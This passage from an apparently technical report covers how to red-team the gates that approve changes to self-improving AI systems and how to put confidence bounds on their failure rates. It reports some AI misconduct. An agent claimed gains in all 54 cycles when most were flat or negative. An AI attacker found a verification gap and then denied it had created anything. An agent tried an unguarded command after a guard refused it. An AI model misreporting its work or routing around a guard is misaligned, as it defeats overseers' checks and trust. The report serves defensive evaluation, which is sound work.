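An outcome check can be wrong, so it needs its own test cases. When an agent writes a new scorer for the Infinity Machine, Ganesan's kernel runs it on at least four cases with known results, including invalid ones that the scorer must not reward. Another agent then tries to build invalid solutions that the scorer accepts, and the kernel reruns each one. These precautions are sensible but insufficient. In one fully automatic run, the scoring direction was reversed and none of the checks caught it.

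### Mixing in harmless proposals

Harmless proposals measure the false rejection rate and keep reviewers from safely assuming that every proposal is an attack. Without them, a person who knew the setup could reject everything without reading it, and an AI reviewer might pick up the same hint from a file name or a shared writing style. The malicious and harmless proposals should therefore match in size and format and arrive in random order. In the hypothetical test of 300 malicious and 600 harmless proposals, a third are malicious, which is probably a far larger share than a real gate would receive. This may make human reviewers more alert than usual, in which case the measured promotion rate for malicious proposals would be lower than in real use.

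The harmless proposals also have to be realistic. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner flagged none of 270 harmless skills, but those skills were artificial and written to contain nothing suspicious. The paper says that skills from real installations, which often run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

Other scanners did much worse. Used as a gate in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's Skill Scanner would have promoted seven of 80 malicious skills and rejected 33 of 60 harmless ones. YARA, a pattern-matching tool, would also have promoted seven malicious skills but rejected 49 of the harmless ones. Guo and colleagues matched their malicious skills with 4,000 harmless ones, and in the worst case a tool borrowed from another field flagged 3,979 of the harmless skills.

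### Reading the decision directly

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what happened in a test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent ran 54 improvement cycles and claimed an improvement every time, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's verdict accepted all 54. The evaluator should instead check whether the change is in the system after the gate has finished.

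Measuring tools can also give wrong results. Two early readings in Philipp's test suggested that a checker had accepted a false proof, because his script had read the program's exit status (the number it returns when it ends) in the wrong place. Direct measurement showed that both were rejections.

Some trials end without a verdict because a machine crashes or time runs out. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* keeps these trials in the denominator, where they count against the system under test. Doing the same for a promotion rate would favor the gate, because each missing verdict would count as a rejection. It is safer to report the rate both ways, with missing verdicts counted as rejections and then as promotions. If ten of the 300 malicious proposals in the invented test had ended without a verdict, and the gate had promoted six of the other 290, the promotion rate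 would lie between 6/300 = 2.0% and 16/300 = 5.3%.

### Fixed catalogues and adaptive attackers

The red team can write all its attacks in advance or let an attacker revise them in response to the gate. A fixed catalogue is easy to rerun, covers kinds of attack the evaluator can list, and tests every version of a gate on the same cases. But it can't show what an attacker would do after a rejection. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), itself a catalogue, warns that its scanner results are therefore not attack success rates.

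Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker adapts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for AI agents against fixed attack templates and against attackers that observed the outcome and tried again. For the defences that did best against the templates, attack success rates were low with the templates but reached up to 50.0% with the adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

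An adaptive attacker may need very little feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that when a gate repeatedly scores changes on the same benchmark, a proposer who sees only earlier promotion decisions can get a worthless change promoted, unless the gate raises its threshold fast enough. The changes in this proof are useless rather than harmful, but the result suggests that "accepted" or "rejected", the only feedback in the invented test, could still help an attacker.

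A catalogue's average also depends on what it contains. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sites and found that 86.6% of them did the same kind of harm and 81% came from two accounts. When they scored detectors on these skills alone, one detector's catch rate changed by 66 percentage points, enough to move VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

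Adaptive attackers don't always do better than fixed attacks, though. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches for new attacks on AI agents, sometimes scored below a simple fixed attack, mostly where the defence was already weak. A real attacker could try both, so the paper takes the better result for each target as the minimum such an attacker could achieve. Suppose a catalogue of fixed attacks succeeds on three of 60 goals and an adaptive attacker succeeds on four, two of them the same. The combined rate is 5/60 = 8.3%, and the evaluator has to report it with the total budget for both.

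### How selecting hard cases inflates the rate

Red teams often try their proposals on a weaker gate first and keep only the ones that pass. This saves money and produces a harder test set, but the promotion rate then applies only to proposals that passed the weaker gate, rather than to all the proposals the red team built.

Let p be the share of all valid malicious proposals that the gate under test accepts, and w the share that the weaker gate accepts. Among the proposals that beat the weaker gate, the share that also beats the gate under test is

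P(both accept) / w.

If the gate under test never accepts anything that the weaker gate rejects, this equals p/w. Suppose the weaker gate accepts 60 of the 300 proposals in the invented test, including all six that the gate under test promotes. If the red team submits only those 60, the promotion rate rises from 6/300 = 2% to 6/60 = 10%, although the gate under test hasn't changed. If the two gates' decisions were unrelated, the selection would make no difference on average. The size of the effect depends on how much the gates' decisions overlap, so correcting for it requires a record of the discarded proposals.

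*RATION* (2026), a study of access control for AI agents, may contain an example. A new attack, hand-written with the defence in mind, succeeded less often than the benchmark's ready-made attacks, which were written without knowledge of the defence. According to the paper, this is probably because the benchmark's developers had already refined their attacks against a stand-in agent.

Selecting attacks by their success rate also makes comparisons between models unfair. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the attack settings with the highest success rates. It excludes any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, because those attacks would be unusually well fitted to that model. It also uses one set of prompts to choose the attacks and another to produce the results.

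If the gate is noisy, some proposals will pass by luck. For example, if a gate promotes every proposal with a 2% chance regardless of its content, about six of 300 will pass. A red team that keeps those six may believe it has found six reliable attacks, but if it submits them again, it should expect 0.12 promotions. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes the same effect in jailbreak research, where reported success can fall sharply when an attack has to work ten times instead of once.

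Selecting proposals is legitimate when the selection is part of the attack. A real attacker might have a copy of a weaker gate and use it as a filter, in which case 10% is the correct promotion rate per submission for that attacker. The evaluator must state this assumption and make sure the budget includes the work on all 300 proposals. The outcome check also discards proposals, but it does so because they are harmless, regardless of any gate's verdict.

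### Seeded defects in a formally verified system

Philipp's test covers the whole sequence, including repair. He built a "verification farm" in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write programs that check the answers of automated reasoning tools. Mathematical proofs establish that these checkers are correct. A human reviews the specifications, which state what the code must do, but not the code itself. The agents' work then must pass a series of automatic gates.

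Some of those gates rest on proofs, including the verified checkers and a "translation validator" that confirms that a question put to a reasoning tool means what it should. Others are ordinary programs that enforce process rules, such as forbidding an agent to edit a frozen specification or hide an unproved assumption.

Philipp first told AI agents to deceive a gate that didn't know about the test. Their safeguards refused the task or halted it, so he switched to an open design with a fixed catalogue of seeded defects, each built to obtain a passing verdict for a false claim. (Refusals depend heavily on the set-up. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that one model refused almost no attack tasks in one arrangement and 84.0% in another, and a refused attack is no evidence that the gate would have held.)

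The evidence that each defect was real came from outside the component under attack. An independent solver confirmed that the proofs were false. For hidden assumptions, Philipp showed that the verifier accepted faulty code with the assumption and rejected it without the assumption. For changes to specifications, he relied on inspection, which is weaker evidence. The table gives the number of defects that got through.

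| Part of the gate | Kind of seeded defect | Seeded | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified checker | False proof | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Translation validator | Faulty or missing translation check | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Process tools | Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Process tools | Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Process tools | Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
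| Process tools | False verdict from trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The checker and validator together accepted 0 of 44 defects, while the process tools accepted 14 of 17 before repair and none afterwards. The difference is real, but the 0 of 44 result is weaker evidence than it looks because 36 of the defects came from the validator's own test suite, so the validator presumably rejected them before the red-team test began.

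The result of 14 out of 17 also depends on what is in the catalogue. Half of the 14 exploited the same omission, the farm's lack of a check for tests that cannot fail. Two more were added only after an outside reviewer had used them to get past a first repair. The result is convincing evidence that the process tools were weak, but it isn't an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed.

Philipp counts six gaps. In three, an existing check covered only part of what it was meant to guard. In the other three, the necessary check was missing or nothing required anyone to run it. He considers the gap in the output code the most serious, where a program could pass verification and still print the wrong verdict. An AI attacker had found that gap before its safeguards halted the work, but it claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp lists as a limitation that his catalogue,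 which one of his own agents wrote, covers only attacks that somebody could name in advance. He also did not build one kind of attack, a harmful change that the specification itself permits.

### Testing again after repair

Philipp measured the fall from 14 to 0 by rerunning the same catalogue that he had written the repairs for. He stresses that the result shows only that the repairs stop those attacks, "not that they stop the next variant". In his own test, the first repair to the output code stopped the attack that prompted it, but the outside reviewer then found two new variants that passed. Later, one of the farm's guards refused a command from an agent doing legitimate clean-up work. The agent tried another command, which that guard did not cover, but a separate permission system stopped it.

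*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that two new safeguards cut an agent's violations from four to one, but it measured both figures on the same 24 scenarios, whose results had guided the choice of safeguards.

To avoid this, the evaluator can hold back some attacks before repairs begin. So and colleagues measured what their gates had accepted using a final set of tasks that no gate ever saw. Holding back whole kinds of attack is best, because a repair for one version often stops its near copies. *Safe Personal RSI* kept 13 attacks out of the process that repaired the assistant's instructions. On these attacks, a repair reduced violations from 29 to 5 in 39 runs with Qwen3-14B, so it carried over to some extent. However, the team had known these attacks while developing the benchmark and had used them in exploratory work. New attacks from people who had no part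 in the repair would be a better test.

### LILY, a detector tested on planted backdoors

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports a larger test that included both malicious and harmless changes. Its tool, LILY, checks for backdoors when someone submits a single change (a "commit") to an open-source program and when a new release comes out. It runs the new version on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system on each input. LILY raises an alarm only if the new version makes a combination of requests that is abnormal for that version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

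The test set covers 13 programs and has 63 backdoored changes (13 commits and 50 releases) and 482 safe changes (432 commits and 50 releases). The researchers inspected all the safe changes by hand. They ran LILY 20 times on every change because the generated inputs differ from run to run.

| Stage | Backdoored runs detected | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
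| Releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

If LILY were the whole gate, its promotion rate for this catalogue would be about 10% for commits and 17% for releases. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that LILY caught every backdoored change at least once in 20 runs. But a gate that runs once per change has one chance to catch it, and LILY caught only 30 of the 50 backdoored releases on every run. Detection also varied widely between programs. At the release stage, LILY caught the backdoors on every run for seven of the 13 programs, but on only 31 of 80 runs for the worst program. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two releases of one program.

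The 63 changes contain only 13 different backdoors, three from real attacks and ten synthetic. The backdoors come from a collection the team published in 2025 for evaluating detection tools. Nobody designed them to get past LILY, so the 10% and 17% rates apply only to this fixed set and may be much lower than an adaptive attacker would achieve.

In another experiment, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already corrupted the record of normal behaviour that LILY uses for comparison. With the same backdoors, detection fell to 140 of 260 runs for commits and 455 of 1,000 for releases. A stricter mode, which discards doubtful parts of the record, raised detection to 233 of 260 and 837 of 1,000. But it also raised false alarms from 18 to 215 in 8,640 runs on safe commits, and from 35 to 182 in 1,000 runs on safe releases.

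## Turning counts into a rate with a stated uncertainty

The counts from a red-team test are evidence about the promotion rate p(G, A, B), but they do not determine it exactly. This is easiest to overlook when no malicious proposal is promoted. Suppose the red team in the invented test had used its five attempts at each of the 60 goals and won no promotions. The observed rate would be zero, but a gate that promotes one malicious proposal in 200 would give the same result 22% of the time. Instead of reporting zero, the evaluator can report an upper bound, a rate above which a result of no promotions would have been unlikely.

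### The bound for zero promotions

Take n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a promotion. The probability that none succeeds is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solve for p:

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The zero-event formula is the simplest case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With x promotions in n trials, the bound is the promotion rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing x or fewer promotions. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the zero-event formula for small medical trials and uses it to plan them. For example, up to 31% of patients on a certain cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment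 is below 31% with 90% confidence.

The 95% confidence describes the method, which produces a bound below the true rate in no more than 5% of tests, whatever that rate is. It does not mean that a particular gate's rate has a 95% chance of being under its bound, because that chance also depends on how good the gate was likely to be before anyone tested it.

There is a shortcut for large n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

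p_upper ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For the clean version of the invented test, the two formulas give:

| Trial unit | Result | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| Goal (five attempts) | 0 of 60 | 4.87% | 5.00% |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A gate's evaluator should likewise ask how thoroughly the test looked for promotions, because a script that misreads the gate's verdicts can also report zero.

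The bound also applies when the red team succeeds. In the original version of the test, six promotions in 300 attempts give an observed rate of 2.0% and an upper bound of 3.9%. Four successful goals out of 60 give an observed rate of 6.7% and an upper bound of 14.6%. The bound per goal is more than twice the observed rate, so reporting only the 6.7% hides a good deal of uncertainty.

A higher confidence level requires more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning, reports that about 45 failure-free episodes are needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same claim takes 59 failure-free trials, or 93 trials if one fails.

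An evaluator must choose between 59 and 93 trials before starting. Suppose the evaluator instead plans to stop after 59 trials if none produced a promotion, and to continue to 93 if exactly one did. A gate with a true rate of 5% then has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. *CORE-RL* recommends extending a test only while certification still looks feasible. This saves trials, but the evaluator then needs a bound that accounts for checking the results more than once.

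### Choosing the trial unit

The clean test's two bounds, 1.0% per attempt and 4.9% per goal, need explanation. If all 300 attempts were independent, the bounds would be equivalent, because an attacker with a 0.99% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in five attempts 4.87% of the time. But attempts at the same goal usually aren't independent. A gate with a good check for one kind of harm will probably reject all five, so the fifth rejection adds little evidence beyond the first.

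In the extreme case, all five attempts at a goal always have the same outcome, so the red team has made only 60 independent observations and the bound is 4.9% per attempt as well as per goal. The true bound per attempt therefore lies between 1.0% and 4.9%. If the goals are independent, an evaluator can safely quote 4.9% for either rate, because the rate per attempt can't exceed the rate per goal. Quoting 1.0% requires evidence that the attempts at each goal were independent too.

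Goals may also depend on one another. In the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a strict rule for adaptive attackers that counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial when each probe depends on the previous answer. A second trial begins only when another operator, or the same program with a new random seed, starts with nothing carried over from the first.

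By this rule, the 60 goals count as 60 trials only if the red team started each one without lessons from the others. If it learned from one goal to the next, it ran a single campaign, which counts as one trial. One clean campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that a campaign succeeds, which is almost no information. Five clean campaigns lower the bound to 45%. Learning across goals therefore makes the red team a better attacker but leaves the evaluator with fewer trials to count.

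In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a method for finding faults in a simulated controller and counted how often it flagged a component in which they had planted no fault. It flagged none of 20 such components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of false flags. Treating the same component under different levels of demand as separate units gives 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%. Zhu and Chang had chosen the component as their unit in advance, so they based their safety claim on the 13.9%. The experiment ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but they did not count these as independent trials. Doing so would have brought the bound close to zero without any new evidence.

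Zhu and Chang also report a separate result of 0 of 20, with an upper limit of 16.8%. This limit is higher than 13.9% because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the 13.9% limit is one-sided and allows the full 5% at the upper end. For a result of zero, the two-sided version of the rule of three is about 3.7/n. A report should state which kind of interval it uses.

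The numerator and denominator must also use the same unit. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts on which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the four by all 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, but the numerator would then count prompts and the denominator responses. The card doesn't report how many responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

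### Applying the bound to 432 blocked attacks

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Soni's system, Antahkarana, blocked all 432 attacks in a set of 500 cases. Antahkarana lets an AI model, which had seven billion parameters in this test, draft actions, but a separate control layer must approve each one before it takes effect. The attacks were prompt injections, so the test mainly concerned actions rather than changes to the system. But Antahkarana also runs the same cases to decide whether to accept a change it has proposed to its own policy.

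If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate, given 0 successes in 432 attacks, is 0.69%, or about one attack in 145. Soni gives no interval and acknowledges that every number comes from his own test suite. He lists statistical guarantees for the learned parts of the system as future work.

The bound would be higher if many of the attacks were variants of a few templates. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

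DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of attacks per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if attacks from the same template are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives an effective sample size. In Kaur's examples, ten attacks per template with ρ = 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, and 25 per template give 3.4. In the second case, the attacks carry only as much information as 29% of their number would if they were independent.

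Soni doesn't report how many templates his attacks came from. For illustration, suppose that there were 24, with 18 attacks each.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of attacks | Bound from effective number | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 432 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 160 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 45 | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 18 | 24 | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The last column models the clustering directly by giving each template its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). Kaur recommends this approach alongside an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound on the full count. Putting the effective number into the Clopper–Pearson formula is only a rough method, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, not the probability of seeing zero successes. In this example, it gives a needlessly high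 bound for the two middle values of ρ.

A clean result can't be used to estimate ρ, because every attack had the same outcome. The evaluator has to estimate it from other data, for instance by running the same attacks against a weaker gate that sometimes fails. Without that estimate, the cautious choice is to assume ρ = 1, which amounts to counting templates instead of attacks. Repeated runs need the same treatment. LILY's 1,260 runs on backdoored code, for example, covered only 13 different backdoors.

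Few developers publish enough detail for readers to make these corrections. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on clustering.

### How many clean trials are enough

The same equation also gives the number of trials needed. If a gate has an unacceptable promotion rate p, the chance that it still passes n independent trials with a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Kaur calls this false certification. To hold it below 5%, the evaluator needs 299 trials for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The number of trials is roughly inversely proportional to the rate.

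These numbers of trials are manageable when each trial is one automated prompt, but a red team may need a day for each goal. At the invented test's rate of one day and $100 per goal, 2,995 goals would cost about $300,000 and occupy one team for more than eight years. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 299,572 trials.

Comparing two gates usually takes more trials than setting a bound on one. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 trials on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, at a one-sided 5% significance level. A test with 300 trials can therefore show that a gate's rate is probably below 1% but be far too small to show which of two such gates is better.

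### Letting the cost of a mistake set the standard

A gate that passes a test with a false certification rate below 5% can still have more than a 5% chance of being unacceptable. Suppose that a promotion rate of 1% is unacceptable and 0.5% is acceptable, and that the owner thinks the two equally likely before the test. A gate at 1% produces 300 clean trials 4.9% of the time, and a gate at 0.5% does so 22.2% of the time. A clean result therefore reduces the odds of the 1% rate from 1 to about 0.22, which leaves an 18% probability that the gate is unacceptable.

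Kaur derives a stricter standard from the costs. Her rule concerns the release of AI models, but the same reasoning applies to a gate. Let p_u be the unacceptable rate and p_s the acceptable one. A clean result in n trials multiplies the odds that the gate is unacceptable by

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Let O₀ be those odds before the test, and L the cost of using a bad gate divided by the cost of needlessly holding back a good one. Using the gate has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are no greater than 1/L. The clean result must therefore satisfy Λ ≤ τ, where

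τ = 1/(L·O₀).

If using a bad gate is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the gate is bad start even, τ is 0.01. The clean result must then reduce those odds by a factor of 100. The table gives the number of trials needed to meet this standard and two weaker ones when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

| Unacceptable rate | False certification below 5% | Odds reduced 10 times | Odds reduced 100 times |
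|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The owner must still choose the assumptions that the rule makes explicit. An owner who initially sees only one chance in 11 that the gate is bad (prior odds of 1 to 10) needs 458 trials instead of 915, so an overconfident owner can justify a smaller test. The number of trials needed also depends on the acceptable rate chosen. If the alternative to a 1% gate were one that never fails, 459 trials would reduce the odds that the gate is bad a hundredfold. The owner should therefore write down the costs, the prior odds and both rates before the test. The rates describe how often this particular red team succeeds, so clean results from a team that would fail against good and bad gates alike (Kaur has a measure for this) are not evidence that the gate is good.

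By the same comparison, a single promotion can be evidence for the lower of two rates. In 300 trials, a gate with a 1% rate should promote about three malicious proposals, and a gate with a 0.5% rate one or two. If the evaluator sees exactly one, the odds of the 1% rate against the 0.5% rate fall to 0.44 times their previous value. The promotion still proves that the gate can fail, and the gate's owner should find out why it did.

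### Predicting success with more attempts

A proposer in a self-improving system may try the same harm far more often than the red team did. The simplest prediction uses the earlier formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. With the 2.0% rate from the original invented test, this gives 9.6% for five attempts and 86.7% for 100. But the red team succeeded on only 6.7% of goals in five attempts. The difference is about two goals and could be chance. It would also arise if the goals differed in difficulty, because some promotions would then be repeat successes on easy goals.

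Suppose, for example, that 10% of goals succeed on 20% of attempts and the other 90% never succeed. The average is again 2.0% per attempt, and the success rate in five attempts is 6.7%, so this fits the test exactly. But the success rate for 100 attempts is now 10%, because the red team has achieved all the easy goals and the others are impossible.

Let θ be the chance of success per attempt at one goal. The share of goals that remain unachieved after k attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^k over all goals. This function is convex in θ, so its average is at least its value at the average θ. The simple formula therefore overstates success when goals differ and the attacker keeps trying the same one, provided it starts from the correct average rate.

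The formula therefore gives a ceiling on the success rate. In the clean version of the test, the success rate for five attempts is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. For 100 attempts, 20 times as many, the ceiling is 1 − (1 − 0.0487)^20 = 63%. This ceiling holds for any mix of easy and hard goals, as long as the chance of success at each goal stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from rejections can exceed it. Even without learning, a test with no promotions in five attempts per goal can't rule out that an attacker with 100 attempts per goal would succeed at more than half of the goals.

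Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer an estimate in place of a ceiling. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success chances of different goals follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many goals are nearly impossible. Averaging (1 − θ)^k over this distribution gives the success rate after k attempts:

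1 − [Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large k, the expression is close to

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·k^(−α),

so the share of goals still unachieved falls as a power of the number of attempts. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average success rate of 9.1% per attempt.

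| Attempts per goal | Every goal at the average rate | Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 89.4% |

Under the Beta distribution, about a quarter of goals are still unachieved after 100 attempts at each, whereas applying the average rate to every goal would imply near-certain success. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the unachieved share by a factor of only about 2.5 (10^0.4).

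### SABER's accuracy

To apply SABER, an evaluator makes a modest number of attempts at each goal and records how many succeed. A maximum-likelihood fit to these counts estimates α and β. The most accurate version of the method then starts from the success rate actually observed with n attempts and projects it to N attempts with the formula

1 − (1 − observed rate)·(n/N)^α.

For example, if the attacker achieves 60% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

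Feng and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, using 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. They ran each combination 10,000 times per request to establish the true success rates, then predicted the rate for 1,000 attempts from 100. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. The comparison method, which applies the simple formula to each request at its own observed rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, that method estimates its rate as zero and so predicts that it will never succeed, however many attempts follow.

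SABER's largest error was about six points, and it tended to underestimate the risk. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but they all come from one benchmark and from attacks whose attempts did not build on each other. An adaptive proposer facing a promotion gate does build on its earlier attempts. Repetition also has a different effect when the gate is fully deterministic, because resubmitting the same proposal can't change the verdict.

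SABER is even less useful when a test has few or no promotions. If there are none, the counts can't determine the shape of the distribution to extrapolate from. Even the six promotions in the original invented test are too few to determine it. A Beta distribution with α = 0.07 and β = 3.43 reproduces both the 2.0% per attempt and the 6.7% per goal, and it predicts a 22% success rate for 100 attempts. The mix of easy and impossible goals described above predicts 10%, and the assumption of equal difficulty predicts 87%. An evaluator who needs to know the success rate for 100 attempts would do better to make 100 attempts, at least on some of the goals.

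How attempts are divided among goals affects how well the fit works. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues fixed the total at 10,000 attempts and varied the number per goal. The estimate of α, which determines how quickly success grows, was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. An evaluator who plans to extrapolate should therefore generally add goals before adding many more attempts per goal.

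Extrapolation also matters when comparing attackers. In the jailbreak data, one attack method succeeded less often than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The order of two gates could reverse in the same way, so a ranking based on one attempt per goal may not hold for a persistent attacker.

This all assumes an attacker who keeps trying for the same harm. An attacker who doesn't mind which harm succeeds can choose a new goal at random for each attempt. Feng and colleagues show that the simple formula is then exact, because every attempt has the average chance of success. With Beta(0.4, 4), 100 attempts at one random goal succeed at least once 74% of the time, while one attempt at each of 100 random goals succeeds at least once 99.99% of the time. An owner who would be badly harmed by any of these changes should use the second figure.

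### The influence of the hardest goals

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived the general shape of the curve without assuming a Beta distribution. Their result depends on the hardest goals, the ones at which an attempt is most likely to fail. Let q be the highest failure probability that goals in the population approach. For large k, the share of goals still unachieved is proportional to

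q^k · k^(−ν),

where ν is larger when goals close to that limit are rarer.

If some goals are almost impossible to achieve, q is 1 and the unachieved share falls only as a power of k, so success grows slowly, as in SABER. If even the hardest goal is achieved in 2% of attempts, q is 0.98 and the unachieved share falls exponentially. After 500 attempts, Beta(0.4, 4) leaves about 14% of goals unachieved, whereas a population in which every goal has at least a 2% chance per attempt leaves no more than 0.004%.

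A short test reveals least about these goals. A goal with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt has a 90% chance of not being achieved in 100 attempts, in which case it looks the same as an impossible one. The Beta distribution always includes goals with rates arbitrarily close to zero. If a real gate has no such goals, SABER will eventually predict too little success, and the data may not show this. If some goals are impossible, it will eventually predict too much. Feng and colleagues suggest an extended model in which a fraction π of goals can never be achieved. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%, but a short test can't measure π well either.

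### Which proposals the bound covers

All these calculations treat the tested proposals as a random sample of the proposals this red team would produce if it continued with the same methods and budget. For a fixed catalogue such as Soni's, the bound covers further attacks only if they resemble those in the catalogue.

Kaur proves that, without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. As with a good record on honest changes, an attacker can concentrate on a flaw that the test rarely samples. If one in 1,000 of the red team's proposals has a flaw that the gate always promotes, and the gate stops everything else, the team has a 74% chance of seeing no promotions in 300 independent attempts. The evaluator then reports a bound of 1.0%, which is correct for this red team but not for an attacker who submits only proposals with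 that flaw.

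## How the strength of the red team limits the conclusion

The confidence bounds from a test describe the red team that ran it, and only the lower bound carries over to the worst-case rate.

### A lower bound but no upper bound

Call the red team R. It kept to the budget B, so it is one of the attackers over whom the worst-case rate is the maximum, and therefore

p(G, R, B) ≤ p_max(G, B).

In the invented test, the red team succeeded on four of 60 goals, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 2.3% on its true rate per goal. The worst-case rate is at least as high as the team's, so 2.3% is also a 95% lower bound on the worst-case rate. The upper bound of 14.6% applies only to the team's rate, because a better attacker might succeed on half the goals. In the clean version of the test, the team's rate is probably below 4.9%, but the worst-case rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

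More trials don't close this gap. Write p̂ for the observed rate, and split its distance from the worst-case rate into two parts:

p_max − p̂ = [p_max − p(G, R, B)] + [p(G, R, B) − p̂].

Sampling error tends to shrink as trials accumulate, but the difference between this red team and the best possible attacker doesn't depend on the number of trials. Suppose the worst-case acceptance rate is 40%. After 60 goals with no malicious change accepted, the evaluator reports an upper bound of 4.9%. After 6,000 such goals, the bound is 0.05%, which is slightly further from 40%.

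The same asymmetry applies to tests of what AI models can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success proves an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring it out. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerabilities in an early benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. A red team using the early set-up could not have told from its own results how far they fell short of the model's ability.

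### Positive controls

To find out whether a red team would have beaten a bad gate, the evaluator can run it against a positive control, which is a gate the evaluator knows to be weak. Kaur describes a red team's strength with two rates, which for a gate are:

q1 = the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unacceptably weak gate

q0 = the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable gate.

These rates take the place of p_u and p_s in her formula for the odds, so n independent failed campaigns multiply the odds that the gate is weak by [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. One failed campaign provides

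|log2((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))| bits.

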